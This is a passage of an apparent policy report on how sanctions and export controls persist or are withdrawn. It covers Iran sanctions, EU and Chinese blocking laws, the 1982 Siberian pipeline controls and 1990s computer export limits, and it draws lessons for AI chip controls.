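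The Congressional Research Service gives four reasons for the banks' hesitation: fear that the United States might still punish them, the opacity of Iran's financial sector, the memory of past fines, and the ban on using dollars. The fear of punishment and the dollar ban come directly from American rules that the relief had left in place. Davis Polk's *JCPOA Implementation Day Raises New Sanctions Challenges* warned clients at the time that foreign companies still risked secondary sanctions unrelated to the nuclear programme. But Iran's banks would have been unattractive even without sanctions. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, classed Iran as high-risk. The remaining American rules therefore explain a good part of the banks' caution, but not all of it.

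Of the sanctions that remained, the bank provision of CISADA was probably the biggest deterrent. The Treasury had taken most Iranian banks off its lists, but not the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of the armed forces whose companies may account for a fifth of Iran's economic output. A European bank that handled a payment for an Iranian builder had to find out whether the IRGC controlled the builder, and it could lose its dollar account if it got this wrong. The fee on one payment would rarely cover the cost of checking.

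Even a licence did not always persuade banks to handle Iran's money. When relief began, Iran had $5.7 billion in Bank Muscat in Omani rials, for which there is little demand outside Oman. In February 2016 OFAC issued a special licence allowing the money to be converted into dollars and then into euros. A Senate subcommittee later reported that OFAC had encouraged two American banks to carry out the exchange and that both had refused. Iran eventually got the money by another route.

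Lawyers call this over-compliance, meaning that a company refuses business the law allows. It also affects goods exempt from sanctions, such as medicine. Iran has had shortages of some Western drugs partly because banks would not finance the sales. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* says that many multinationals refuse all dealings with listed companies anywhere in the world, even where OFAC's rules don't require it.

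### The reversal

President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. Companies had 90 days, until 6 August, to end some kinds of business, including trade in cars and precious metals, and 180 days, until 4 November, to end the rest, including oil, shipping and banking.

Restoring the sanctions took little legal work. The government had last renewed the statutory waivers in January, and it now revoked them or let them lapse. On 6 August, President Trump issued Executive Order 13846 to replace all the orders that President Obama had revoked. The sanctions in those orders therefore returned no later than the ones in the waived statutes. Revoking a rule protects companies only if those who want it back would find it hard to restore.

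On 5 November the Treasury added more than 700 people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists. By then much of the business had gone. The table shows Iran's crude oil sales in barrels a day, which can only be estimated because tankers carrying Iranian oil often hide their movements.

| Buyer | 2011 | May 2018 | October 2018 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600,000 | over 520,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
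| China | 550,000 | 700,000 | 838,000 | 600,000 |
| India | 320,000 | 620,000 | 354,000 | 0 |
| Japan | 325,000 | 133,000 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 230,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| All buyers | 2.5 million | 2.45 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |

Iran's total oil sales fell by about a third between May and October, before the oil sanctions had legally returned. South Korea and Japan had stopped buying. Washington then granted temporary exceptions to eight buyers, including both countries. Those exceptions ended in May 2019.

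The European Union had not reimposed its own sanctions, and its blocking statute forbade European companies to comply with the American ones. Most of these companies still gave up the benefits of sanctions relief in under six months, though the relief had taken two years to negotiate. Total gave up its gas project, Renault and Citroën suspended their investments, and Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd stopped shipping to Iran. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected the Iranian banks on the American sanctions lists. Even the Rhum gas field in the North Sea, which supplies about 5% of Britain's gas demand, depended on a renewed American licence because an Iranian state company owned part of it.

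### Making the sanctions harder to lift

Joe Biden became president in 2021 wanting to rejoin the agreement, but kept all the first Trump administration's sanctions in place while his officials negotiated. These were harder to remove than the earlier sanctions because the Trump administration had named the IRGC a foreign terrorist organisation in April 2019 and listed Iran's central bank under the terrorism order, 13224, that September. The nuclear agreement never covered terrorism sanctions. Returning to its terms alone would therefore have allowed countries to buy Iranian oil again, but left the bank that collects the payments on a terrorism list. Iran demanded that the listing be removed too, and the talks broke down in 2022.

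The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) explains that the Treasury has listed many parties under several legal authorities at once. The extra listings may add no restrictions, but they can affect how a later government lifts the sanctions. If three orders block a company's assets, revoking one leaves the assets blocked.

### The return of UN sanctions

The Security Council had imposed its own sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear agreement, lifted them in January 2016 but included a **snapback** clause for restoring them. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions, and Russia and China could not use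 their own vetoes to prevent this.

The United States tried to use the snapback clause in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. Nearly all the other Security Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021. France, Germany and Britain, which had never left, invoked the clause on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, and the old UN sanctions came back on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the clause would have expired. The EU restored its own sanctions within days. Russia and China maintain that the three countries' use of the clause was invalid.

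The UN measures had been out of force for more than nine years, so they closely fit this report's definition of a revival. Their return may also have extended the American measures. Under CISADA, a bank can lose its dollar account for helping parties under UN sanctions, so banks then faced that risk with every party restored to the UN list, although the United States had probably listed most of them already.

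### The Chinese refineries

China buys about 90% of Iran's oil exports, according to an OFAC alert of April 2026. Many of the buyers are independent refineries in Shandong province, known as "teapots". Since 2025 the Treasury has put five Chinese refining companies on its main blacklist, the Specially Designated Nationals list. The largest is Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), a commentary by a Chinese lawyer, reports that the alert warned foreign banks that they too could face sanctions for handling the refineries' payments.

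The legal basis for the sanctions is Executive Order 13846, which reversed the relief in 2018, together with Executive Order 13902 of January 2020. Order 13902 initially covered construction, mining, manufacturing and textiles, but it let the Treasury add other sectors. The Biden administration issued no Iran sanctions orders of its own, but it used that power to add oil in October 2024 without needing a new order. The Secretary of Commerce's new power to add countries to the chip controls works in much the same way.

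A small refinery that buys in yuan and sells at home has little need for dollars, which may be why the threat has worked less well on these companies than on European banks. Hengli has more international business to lose, and so do the banks that serve it. In May 2026 China ordered companies under its jurisdiction not to comply with the five listings. According to Squire Patton Boggs, Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that foreign banks obeying the order could lose access to the American financial system.

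### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and the fighting paused in April. In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum that promised the eventual end of all American sanctions. On 22 June OFAC issued a general licence permitting sales of Iranian oil until 21 August. Fighting resumed, and OFAC revoked the licence on 7 July, after 15 days, so an oil company that had waited to see whether it would last lost nothing. The 2016 relief had lasted more than two years.

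In August the Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a new campaign against Iran's remaining trade that still relies on the 2018 order. In October the Treasury used that order to list an Indian national, a director of an Indian shipping services company, according to the notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 8, 2026* (2026). The separate effect of the sanctions is now hard to measure because the American navy is also blockading Iran. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* stated in November that no Iranian oil was at sea beyond the blockade.

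The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 was due to expire on 31 December 2026, but Congress extended it to 2031 in a law mainly about Russia, which President Trump signed. Senate majority leader John Thune called the Iran clause a late addition that troubled nobody "because we would do it anyway", according to E&E News' *Senate adding Iran sanctions to Russia bill*. ComplexDiscovery's *Senate Passes Graham Sanctions Act, Shifting Russia Pressure From Policy to Statute* reports that Maia Nikoladze of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, considered the extension largely symbolic. Most of the other Iran laws and orders have no expiry date, which supports that view. But the extension had some practical effect, because the penalties for insurers of Iran's state oil and tanker companies expire when the act does.

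### Which scheme failed?

The four tests give an odd result for Iran. Nearly all the legal text remained, officials have reused it constantly, and its reach is wider than it was just before relief began. Additions since then include sanctions on metals and manufacturing and a foreign direct product rule for Iran. On those results alone, Iran would be the clearest ratchet in this report.

But the scheme that failed was the agreement to give sanctions relief. The sanctions that outlasted it were up to twenty years older, and the later additions came from a president who wanted more pressure on Iran, not from the agreement. On the fourth test, Congress would almost certainly have kept the sanctions if the agreement had never existed, and Thune said nearly as much. With the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, the failed scheme itself created the wider jurisdiction. Iran therefore provides little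 evidence that failed schemes leave new law behind.

Snapback is the exception. The agreement's negotiators wrote it to hold Iran to a bargain in which trade was the reward, and it remained usable for seven years after the United States withdrew. By the time the Europeans used it, American sanctions had long since removed most of that trade.

One lesson that carries over to compute controls concerns waivers. The Iran waivers were formal acts under powers that Congress had granted, with known end dates, yet they gave companies too little security for long investments. BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was an even weaker assurance. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so its owner has as much reason as Total had to ask what the next government will do.

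The other lesson, that companies stay cautious after sanctions are lifted, applies less evenly to AI chips. Banks avoided Iran because each payment earned them little, checking it was expensive, and they could lose their dollar business over a mistake. A company selling thousands of AI chips earns a great deal from one order and can afford to investigate the buyer. The limited evidence suggests that such sellers were not especially cautious after May 2025. BIS later told data centres that they could keep using chips they already had, which it would hardly have needed to do if every seller had held back. Over-compliance seems more likely among the banks, insurers and small distributors around the chip trade, whose position is closer to the Austrian bank's.

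## Do foreign blocking laws limit these rules or add another lasting layer?

In 2018 the European Commission extended the EU's Blocking Statute to protect trade with Iran. The law forbade European companies to obey the American sanctions, but they left Iran that year anyway. China has written several similar laws since 2020, and in May 2026 it ordered companies for the first time not to comply with particular foreign measures. So far no government has used a blocking law against the American chip controls.

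### How a blocking law works

The EU blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (EUR-Lex, 1996), lists eight American acts and regulations on Cuba and Iran in its annex. It forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the listed laws, directly or through a subsidiary, but lets the Commission exempt a company that would otherwise suffer serious damage. It bars European courts from recognising or enforcing foreign judgments that give effect to those laws. It also entitles a company to recover its losses from whoever caused them, if necessary by seizing that party's property in the EU.

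Suppose an American family sues a Spanish company in Miami under Title III of the Helms-Burton Act, over a hotel in Havana. The EU's blocking law forbids the company to give up the hotel in order to comply with the act. If the family wins $10 million, it cannot collect the money from the company's property in Spain. If it collects from the company's New York bank account instead, the company can sue the family in Spain for the same sum, but can recover it only if the family has assets in Europe. The blocking law also forbids complying with requests from American courts, so a company may need the European Commission's permission even to defend itself. In 2020 a judge in Miami paused a suit against the Spanish hotel group Iberostar while it waited for that permission.

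The Austrian bank in the previous section's example would break the statute if it dropped its Iranian client to keep its dollar account, and it could lose the account if it kept the client. Conflict of Laws' *The Renaissance of the Blocking Statute* (2018) notes that both sides allow exemptions for hardship, and that American courts may excuse a company that a foreign government has forced to disobey. But neither side has much reason to be generous. The statute is meant to put counter-pressure on Washington at the expense of European companies, and each exemption the Commission grants reduces that pressure.

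### What the Court of Justice asked of Telekom

Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Germany, bought its telephone and internet services from Telekom, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. About half of the group's turnover came from the United States. When the US Treasury put Bank Melli back on its main blacklist in 2018, Telekom ended all its contracts with the bank early, without giving reasons or asking the European Commission for an exemption. A German court ordered Telekom to continue the service until the normal notice periods ran out. Bank Melli wanted more and appealed, and the Hamburg appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU blocking statute.

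The Court of Justice of the European Union settled three points in its December 2021 judgment, according to its own summary, *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021). The ban applies even if no American official has ordered the company to do anything, because the threat in the sanctions is enough. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. And a national court may cancel the termination unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. The German court had to weigh Telekom's likely losses in America against the aims of the statute, and could hold against Telekom its failure to apply for an exemption.

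The ruling's change to the burden of proof matters most in practice. Before the ruling, German law left that burden entirely with Bank Melli, which had no access to Telekom's internal papers. A European company that drops a sanctioned customer now needs a commercial reason it can document.

Letting courts weigh a company's likely losses weakens the blocking statute where the American threat is strongest. A company with half its business in the United States can show that it would lose a great deal, so a court has more reason to let it comply with American law. A small exporter with no American sales can show much less, but it was also less likely to obey Washington. Companies can instead ask the Commission for an exemption, but the Hamburg court doubted that this would protect them. According to the law firm Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the court thought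 that the Commission grants exemptions restrictively and that a risk of economic loss alone is not enough to get one.

### Did companies stay in Iran?

Most large EU companies pulled out of Iran despite the EU's blocking statute. EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Imports, which were mainly oil, almost disappeared, and exports fell by more than half. Food and medicine, which American law permitted, made up a good part of the remaining trade, so even that trade is weak evidence that the statute worked.

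The penalties, which the statute leaves to each member state, help to explain this. Germany's maximum fine is €500,000, a tiny fraction of what BNP Paribas forfeited to the United States. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, describes the statute's application as limited and member states' approaches to it as diverging.

The EU's blocking statute has worked at least once, on a small scale. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG, which an American investment firm was buying, closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers. Austria opened proceedings under the statute, and BAWAG obtained an American licence and restored the accounts. Washington had little to lose by giving way in this case, and far more at stake in Iran's oil.

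European governments also tried to bypass the banks. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that would let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money there. If a German firm sold medicine to a Tehran hospital and a French firm bought pistachios from an Iranian grower, the French buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX, and a matching body in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the grower. Because no payment would cross the Iranian border, banks would not risk losing their dollar accounts.

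INSTEX completed one transaction, an export of medical goods in March 2020 reportedly worth about €500,000. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in early 2023 and blamed Iran for repeatedly refusing to use it. Iran had wanted a channel for oil, but INSTEX dealt only in goods that the United States had mostly not sanctioned. INSTEX also needed European imports from Iran to balance the exports, and there were few without oil.

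The EU still had good reasons to resist. In 2018 Iran was complying with the nuclear agreement, which the Security Council had endorsed, and the trade was lawful in every country where it took place. The European Commission presented the 2018 update to the blocking statute as part of its support for the agreement, under which trade with Iran had become normal again. But the EU's method was weak because the statute bound only European companies, which the United States was already threatening.

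### A statute without its original purpose

*The EU and UK Act to Implement the Iran Sanctions Snapback* (2025) lists bans on trade in gold and on supplying nuclear and missile goods among the sanctions that the EU restored in September 2025. The EU also banned imports of Iranian oil and froze the assets of major Iranian banks. European law therefore now forbids much of the trade that the Commission extended the blocking statute to protect.

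The annex still lists the American sanctions on Iran. EU law now requires a European company to stop buying Iranian oil, but the company may not drop any other Iranian business that remains lawful in Europe to comply with the American sanctions. The two sets of rules don't contradict each other, but a company has to work out which one it is obeying.

The annex to the EU blocking statute has been out of date before. The 1996 version listed the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act. Congress removed Libya from the act in 2006, but the EU did not amend the annex until 2018, and then only because it needed to add the Iran sanctions. An outdated entry like this does little harm, because there is no longer a sanction to comply with.

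The EU blocking statute's long life has also been useful to European companies. Its entry on Cuba has covered Title III lawsuits since 1996, so these companies already had a law against such suits when the Trump administration first allowed them.

Britain kept the blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), when it left the EU, and the Secretary of State grants exemptions under the British version. A bank with offices in London and Paris that wants to obey an American sanction may now need permission from two authorities.

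Since 2014 the Commission has been able to add foreign laws to the annex by itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects within two months. This power renews every five years unless either opposes renewal. The Commission could extend the statute to new disputes fairly easily, but it has been slow to do so. In 2021 it said it would consider strengthening the law and held a consultation that autumn, but it has not changed the law since.

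The hardest current test of blocking laws concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC). In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people who assist the court, and on 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that European banks, insurers and technology companies now risk secondary sanctions for serving it. Palestine News Network's *EU weighs activating Blocking Statute to protect the ICC against US sanctions* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Commission was considering using the EU's Blocking Statute. Justice Commissioner Michael McGrath still gave no clear answer when reporters asked on 4 December, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne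 ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

The American measures give companies six months, until about 9 April 2027, to wind down their dealings with the court. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul 2026) urges the Commission to act before that wind-down licence expires. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, so the Commission would have to adopt the change by early February unless both agreed to waive the wait. The court sits on EU territory and every member state has supported it at some time, so if the EU does not extend the statute in this case, it seems unlikely to do so for foreign-made chips.

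Nothing in the text of the EU Blocking Statute would prevent the EU from adding US chip controls to the statute's annex. The annex already includes one American re-export rule, which restricts sending US goods to Iran from other countries. But several member states cooperate with the United States on chip controls, and European objections to the AI Diffusion Rule were about its country tiers, not US jurisdiction.

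### China's laws

China's first instrument, the Unreliable Entity List of September 2020, let the Commerce Ministry restrict trade with foreign companies that cut off Chinese ones without a commercial reason, and four more laws followed.

| Law | What it is directed at | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Rules, January 2021 | Foreign measures that stop Chinese companies trading with third countries | Commerce Ministry can forbid compliance; injured companies can sue |
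| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | Discriminatory foreign restrictions on China or Chinese companies | Government can impose counter-sanctions; injured companies can sue |
| Decree 834, April 2026 | Threats to supply chains, including unlawful information gathering in China | Investigations, trade and investment limits, special levies |
| Decree 835, April 2026 | Improper extraterritorial jurisdiction of any kind | Ban on compliance, Malicious Entity List, fines; injured companies can sue |

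The EU statute applies automatically to every law it lists, but the Chinese Blocking Rules don't require companies to resist a foreign measure until the Commerce Ministry issues an order about it. The ministry issued none for more than five years, so companies in China avoided the Austrian bank's position.

Decree 835 is much broader. Under the text in Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the Justice Ministry, with other departments, decides whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate link with the country claiming jurisdiction, the harm to China or its citizens, and any other factor it finds relevant. Once it announces a finding, "no organization or individual" may implement the measure, though Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exemption.

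Companies that promote or take part in a banned measure can be put on the Malicious Entity List. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the consequences include refused visas, frozen assets, fines and bans on trade, investment and data transfers. The government can also apply them to any organisation that a listed company controls or helps to run. That is wider than the American Affiliates Rule, which had a 50% ownership threshold. No company appears to be on the list yet.

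Decree 834 may hinder export controls less visibly, by restricting access to information. American rules such as the Affiliates Rule and the foundry rule increasingly depend on sellers knowing their customers, and much of the information they need is in China. Morrison Foerster reports that the decree allows action against anyone who gathers supply-chain information there in violation of Chinese law. A foundry could therefore risk breaking Chinese law by making inquiries that American law requires.

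### The first orders

On 2 May 2026 the Commerce Ministry used the Blocking Rules for the first time, forbidding anyone in China to recognise, enforce or comply with the American sanctions on the five refineries that had bought Iranian oil. The order covers the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, regardless of their head offices' policies. Those that disobey risk warnings and fines, and the refineries can sue them.

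The ministry has a reasonable case. A refinery in Shandong that buys Iranian oil in yuan and sells petrol to Chinese drivers has no evident link with the United States, and the UN sanctions that returned in 2025 do not ban buying Iranian oil. Like the EU in 2018, China was defending trade that its own law allows.

It is unclear whether the order has helped the refineries. No public evidence shows that a foreign bank has resumed business with them because of it. President Trump said after visiting China in May that he was considering lifting the sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster, but presidents have many reasons to offer concessions around a summit.

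The second order concerned a European subsidy investigation, not sanctions. The European Commission was investigating whether subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had distorted competition in Europe, and had reportedly required Chinese banks to hand over extensive records held in China. On 15 May the Justice Ministry found that this was an improper exercise of jurisdiction and forbade everyone to assist. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that China took five years to issue an order under the 2021 rules but only a month to invoke Decree 835. The law firm thinks the second order arguably applies to people outside China, although it is unclear what it would require of them.

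The ministry did the same in August, when the Commission investigated Chinese retailer JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) quotes the ministry's complaint that the Commission had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information" located in China.

The EU is entitled to ask who is paying for the takeover of a German retailer, and it can hardly find out without records from the buyer's country. The buyer's government also has a point, since states commonly object when foreign officials collect evidence on their territory without permission. An agreement on sharing evidence would serve both sides better than an order not to cooperate, and Decree 835 itself mentions treaties and consultations as ways to settle overlapping claims.

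These two orders are the best evidence that blocking laws spread to other matters. However, officials wrote a broad law in April and used it broadly in May, rather than stretching an old sanctions law to cover subsidies. They had complained about the EU's subsidy inquiries since at least January 2025. In Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026), Vice Minister Wu Yanjun described the year's new rules as part of a "legal toolkit" that China will keep developing for five years.

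### Chinese courts

Private lawsuits may affect companies more than the orders do, because courts can award damages without a ministry decision. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a case about an ordinary shipment.

In October 2022 the Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance camera maker on the US Entity List, hired the carrier Ocean Network Express to ship cameras to Panama. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who would use it. Hikvision's subsidiary said only that some was going on to Venezuela and Nicaragua. The carrier judged the risk under American rules too high, and in June 2023 it sent everything back to Shanghai, relying on a contract clause allowing it to return risky cargo.

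The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered it to pay the full value of the cameras with interest. The contract between a Hong Kong company and a Singaporean one specified Singapore law, but the court held that the Chinese act overrode that choice. The Supreme People's Court published the decision in June 2026, which will encourage other courts to follow it.

The Entity List restricts sales to Hikvision, not deliveries of its cameras, so the carrier probably did more than the list required, though the two destinations gave it other reasons to worry. If courts make companies pay for such caution, companies have a reason to do only what American rules require. That would limit the practical reach of extraterritorial rules, which often exceeds their text.

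An earlier case was similar. In November 2024 the Nanjing Maritime Court took a sanctions dispute although the contract provided for arbitration in Singapore. This appears to be the dispute that Caixin's *Inside China’s Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) calls the first successful suit under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. In that suit, the claimant had a foreign ship arrested, and the other side settled within 39 days for about 86 million yuan.

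The pending suits by Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, are harder. In July 2023 Haiyue tried to pay a Hong Kong company about $40 million for oil, but the two American banks handling the transfers never completed them. Seven months later the Treasury blacklisted the Hong Kong company as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The banks then told Haiyue that its money was frozen or had gone to the Treasury. In February and March 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money plus interest.

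The Treasury had not sanctioned Haiyue, so the courts would have to extend the act to a Chinese company that lost money because of sanctions on someone else. No ruling is publicly known. If Haiyue wins, an American bank that obeys an order in New York could be held liable for it in Shanghai, and it would have to weigh that risk against its earnings in China. European companies that left Iran never faced a comparable cost at home.

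### China's own extraterritorial controls

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China's Commerce Ministry announced rare earth controls that resembled the American rules it objected to. Besides setting a 0.1% threshold for Chinese content, they extended Chinese jurisdiction to foreign products made with Chinese rare earth technology, the same approach as the foreign direct product rule. They also applied China's restricted lists to companies at least 50% owned by a listed party.

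Suppose a Japanese company sells a $2,000 motor to a factory in Mexico, and its magnets contain $3 worth of Chinese rare earths. The Chinese share is 0.15%, so the Japanese company would have needed a licence from Beijing. The ministry intended to refuse licences for military users and to decide case by case on supplies for making the most advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

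The parts that bound foreigners were due to start on 1 December 2025. They have never applied, because the suspension came first.

China also restricts foreigners without those controls. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The listing forbids people in any country from passing them dual-use goods of Chinese origin (Tao and Qi, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, 2026). In August China imposed countermeasures on six American entities for supporting US sanctions over Xinjiang, and on a US company that tests compliance (Global Times, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*, 2026).

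Chinese officials can partly answer the charge of hypocrisy. Decree 835 objects only to *improper* extraterritorial jurisdiction and claims a right to jurisdiction over conduct with an appropriate link to China, which is close to Voetelink's test of a genuine link. But three dollars' worth of Chinese metal in a Japanese motor is a weak link, as weak as an American machine in a Taiwanese factory. The October controls make more sense as leverage than as an application of the principle, because they gave China something to suspend in exchange for the United States suspending the Affiliates Rule.

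### The response to the November 2026 chip rule

China objected to the American remote-access rule the day after its announcement. The Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

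No blocking measure had followed by early December, and in the meantime China extended its suspension of the gallium ban.

China's 2021 Blocking Rules and Decree 835 would both cover the new American rule, which stops Chinese companies from renting computers in Malaysia or Mexico. The Blocking Rules were written for foreign measures that cut off trade with third countries. Under Decree 835, the Justice Ministry could forbid everyone to implement the American rule. A Chinese AI company refused service by a data centre could then sue the operator in Shanghai.

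A Chinese court judgment against a foreign data-centre operator would probably achieve little. An operator in Malaysia with no assets in China could ignore it. One with large Chinese interests might fear it, but if it kept serving the customer without an American licence, it could lose its supply of Nvidia chips and soon have nothing to rent out. A blocking law can make it expensive to refuse the customer, but it cannot replace those chips. Iranian oil was different because China could buy it without American help.

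The rule's timing also gives some reason to doubt that the laws deter governments. BIS issued it seven months after Decree 835 and six months after the refinery order, and it extended American control over Chinese customers abroad. The threat to withhold rare earths had a clearer effect, since the Affiliates Rule was suspended within weeks.

### Liability after the foreign rule has gone

A blocking law can also expose companies to lawsuits for complying with a foreign rule after that rule has stopped applying. Suppose a German supplier cancelled an order from a half-Chinese-owned distributor during the weeks when the Affiliates Rule applied. The stay removed the American reason for the cancellation but did not undo the distributor's loss. The distributor's Chinese shareholder could in principle still sue the supplier in China, much as Wingtech did over a Dutch government order that the minister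 had already suspended.

The same could happen with a compute scheme. If BIS withdrew the remote-access rule in 2028, after China had banned compliance with it, the data centres that had turned away Chinese customers since 2026 could still owe damages for having complied. The withdrawal would not settle those claims, and a company with assets in China would have to wait for Chinese courts or an agreement between the two governments to settle them.

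## When have such controls been withdrawn?

European governments told their companies to ignore American law in 1982, as they did over Iran in 2018. The first time, the United States gave way in less than five months and deleted a rule under which it had claimed jurisdiction over goods made in Europe. It has since loosened its controls on computers and encryption, and in 2025 Congress repealed a set of secondary sanctions on Syria.

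### The Siberian gas pipeline

In 1981 European companies signed contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Its compressor stations needed turbines, which the manufacturers built around rotors designed by General Electric. After Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December, President Reagan held Moscow partly responsible. On 30 December the United States extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to include pipeline and refinery equipment.

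*Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation*, a set of US government documents from the time, describes how the Commerce Department extended these controls on 22 June 1982 to goods that American companies' foreign subsidiaries made without American parts, and to goods that independent foreign companies made under licence with technology they already had. The second extension worked much like a foreign direct product rule (FDPR), since a rotor might be American only in its design. It also disrupted existing contracts. For example, a French licensee of General Electric that had promised in 1981 to deliver rotors now needed the US government's permission.

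American officials argued that Western Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas, and that the Soviet Union would spend the earnings on strategic technology. The argument about dependence has looked stronger since Russia cut its gas supplies to Europe in 2022. But some of these officials doubted the method. In a February 1982 paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions*, the State Department opposed extending the sanctions to subsidiaries and licensees, at least for the time being. It predicted that doing so would be "extremely divisive" in the alliance and called the legal authority over licensees "murky".

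The European Community protested formally in August. Its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* called the new rules "unlawful under international law". Britain used a 1980 blocking law to forbid four companies to comply with them. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver compressors it had already built, and they left Le Havre on a Soviet ship within days. Companies in Italy and West Germany also went ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), and the United States responded by barring exports of American oil and gas equipment and technology to the companies that had defied it. Dresser France's parent company therefore had to stop sharing technology with it.

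A Dutch court reached the same result without any government order. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a parent in Houston, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones, used to prospect for oil and gas, to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver them because of the embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the president of the district court in The Hague found that international law gave the United States no authority over the sale. Sensor was Dutch, so the United States could not rely on nationality. It could not rely on the sale's effects either, because a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had no direct and illicit effect inside the United States. The court ordered Sensor to deliver or pay a daily penalty.

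On 13 November 1982 President Reagan announced the end of the pipeline controls, saying that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France promptly denied being party to any such agreement. The Commerce Department removed the June and December controls and lifted the penalties on the European companies. President Carter's 1978 licence requirement for oil and gas exploration equipment stayed in force until 1987.

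Cogswell, in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*, calls the episode a major crisis in relations with Western Europe. The crisis was probably the main reason for the withdrawal. The controls were also failing, as the European equipment was being shipped anyway, and they had cost American companies orders. Caterpillar, for example, had lost a contract for pipe-laying machines to its Japanese rival Komatsu.

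In 1985, Congress amended the export control act so that a president who imposed controls for foreign policy reasons could no longer stop exports under existing contracts, except in response to a breach of the peace that directly threatened American strategic interests. This would have protected most of the pipeline contracts. But Congress left in place the president's power over foreign subsidiaries and licensees, so the president could still block their new contracts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which replaced the old act, has no comparable general protection. Companies now rely on the grace periods that BIS chooses to grant, such as the four months it gave foundries making chips for Huawei.

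### Speed limits for computers

Long before the AI chip rules, the United States controlled computer exports by how fast the machines could calculate. Officials calculated a machine's "composite theoretical performance" from its specifications, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers, much as the AI Diffusion Rule later sorted them into three groups. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limit was at first lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

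The table gives the level above which a sale to a tier 3 country needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examines the last increase measured in MTOPS. The final two rows use a newer unit, weighted teraflops (WT).

| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS |
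| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | 0.75 WT |
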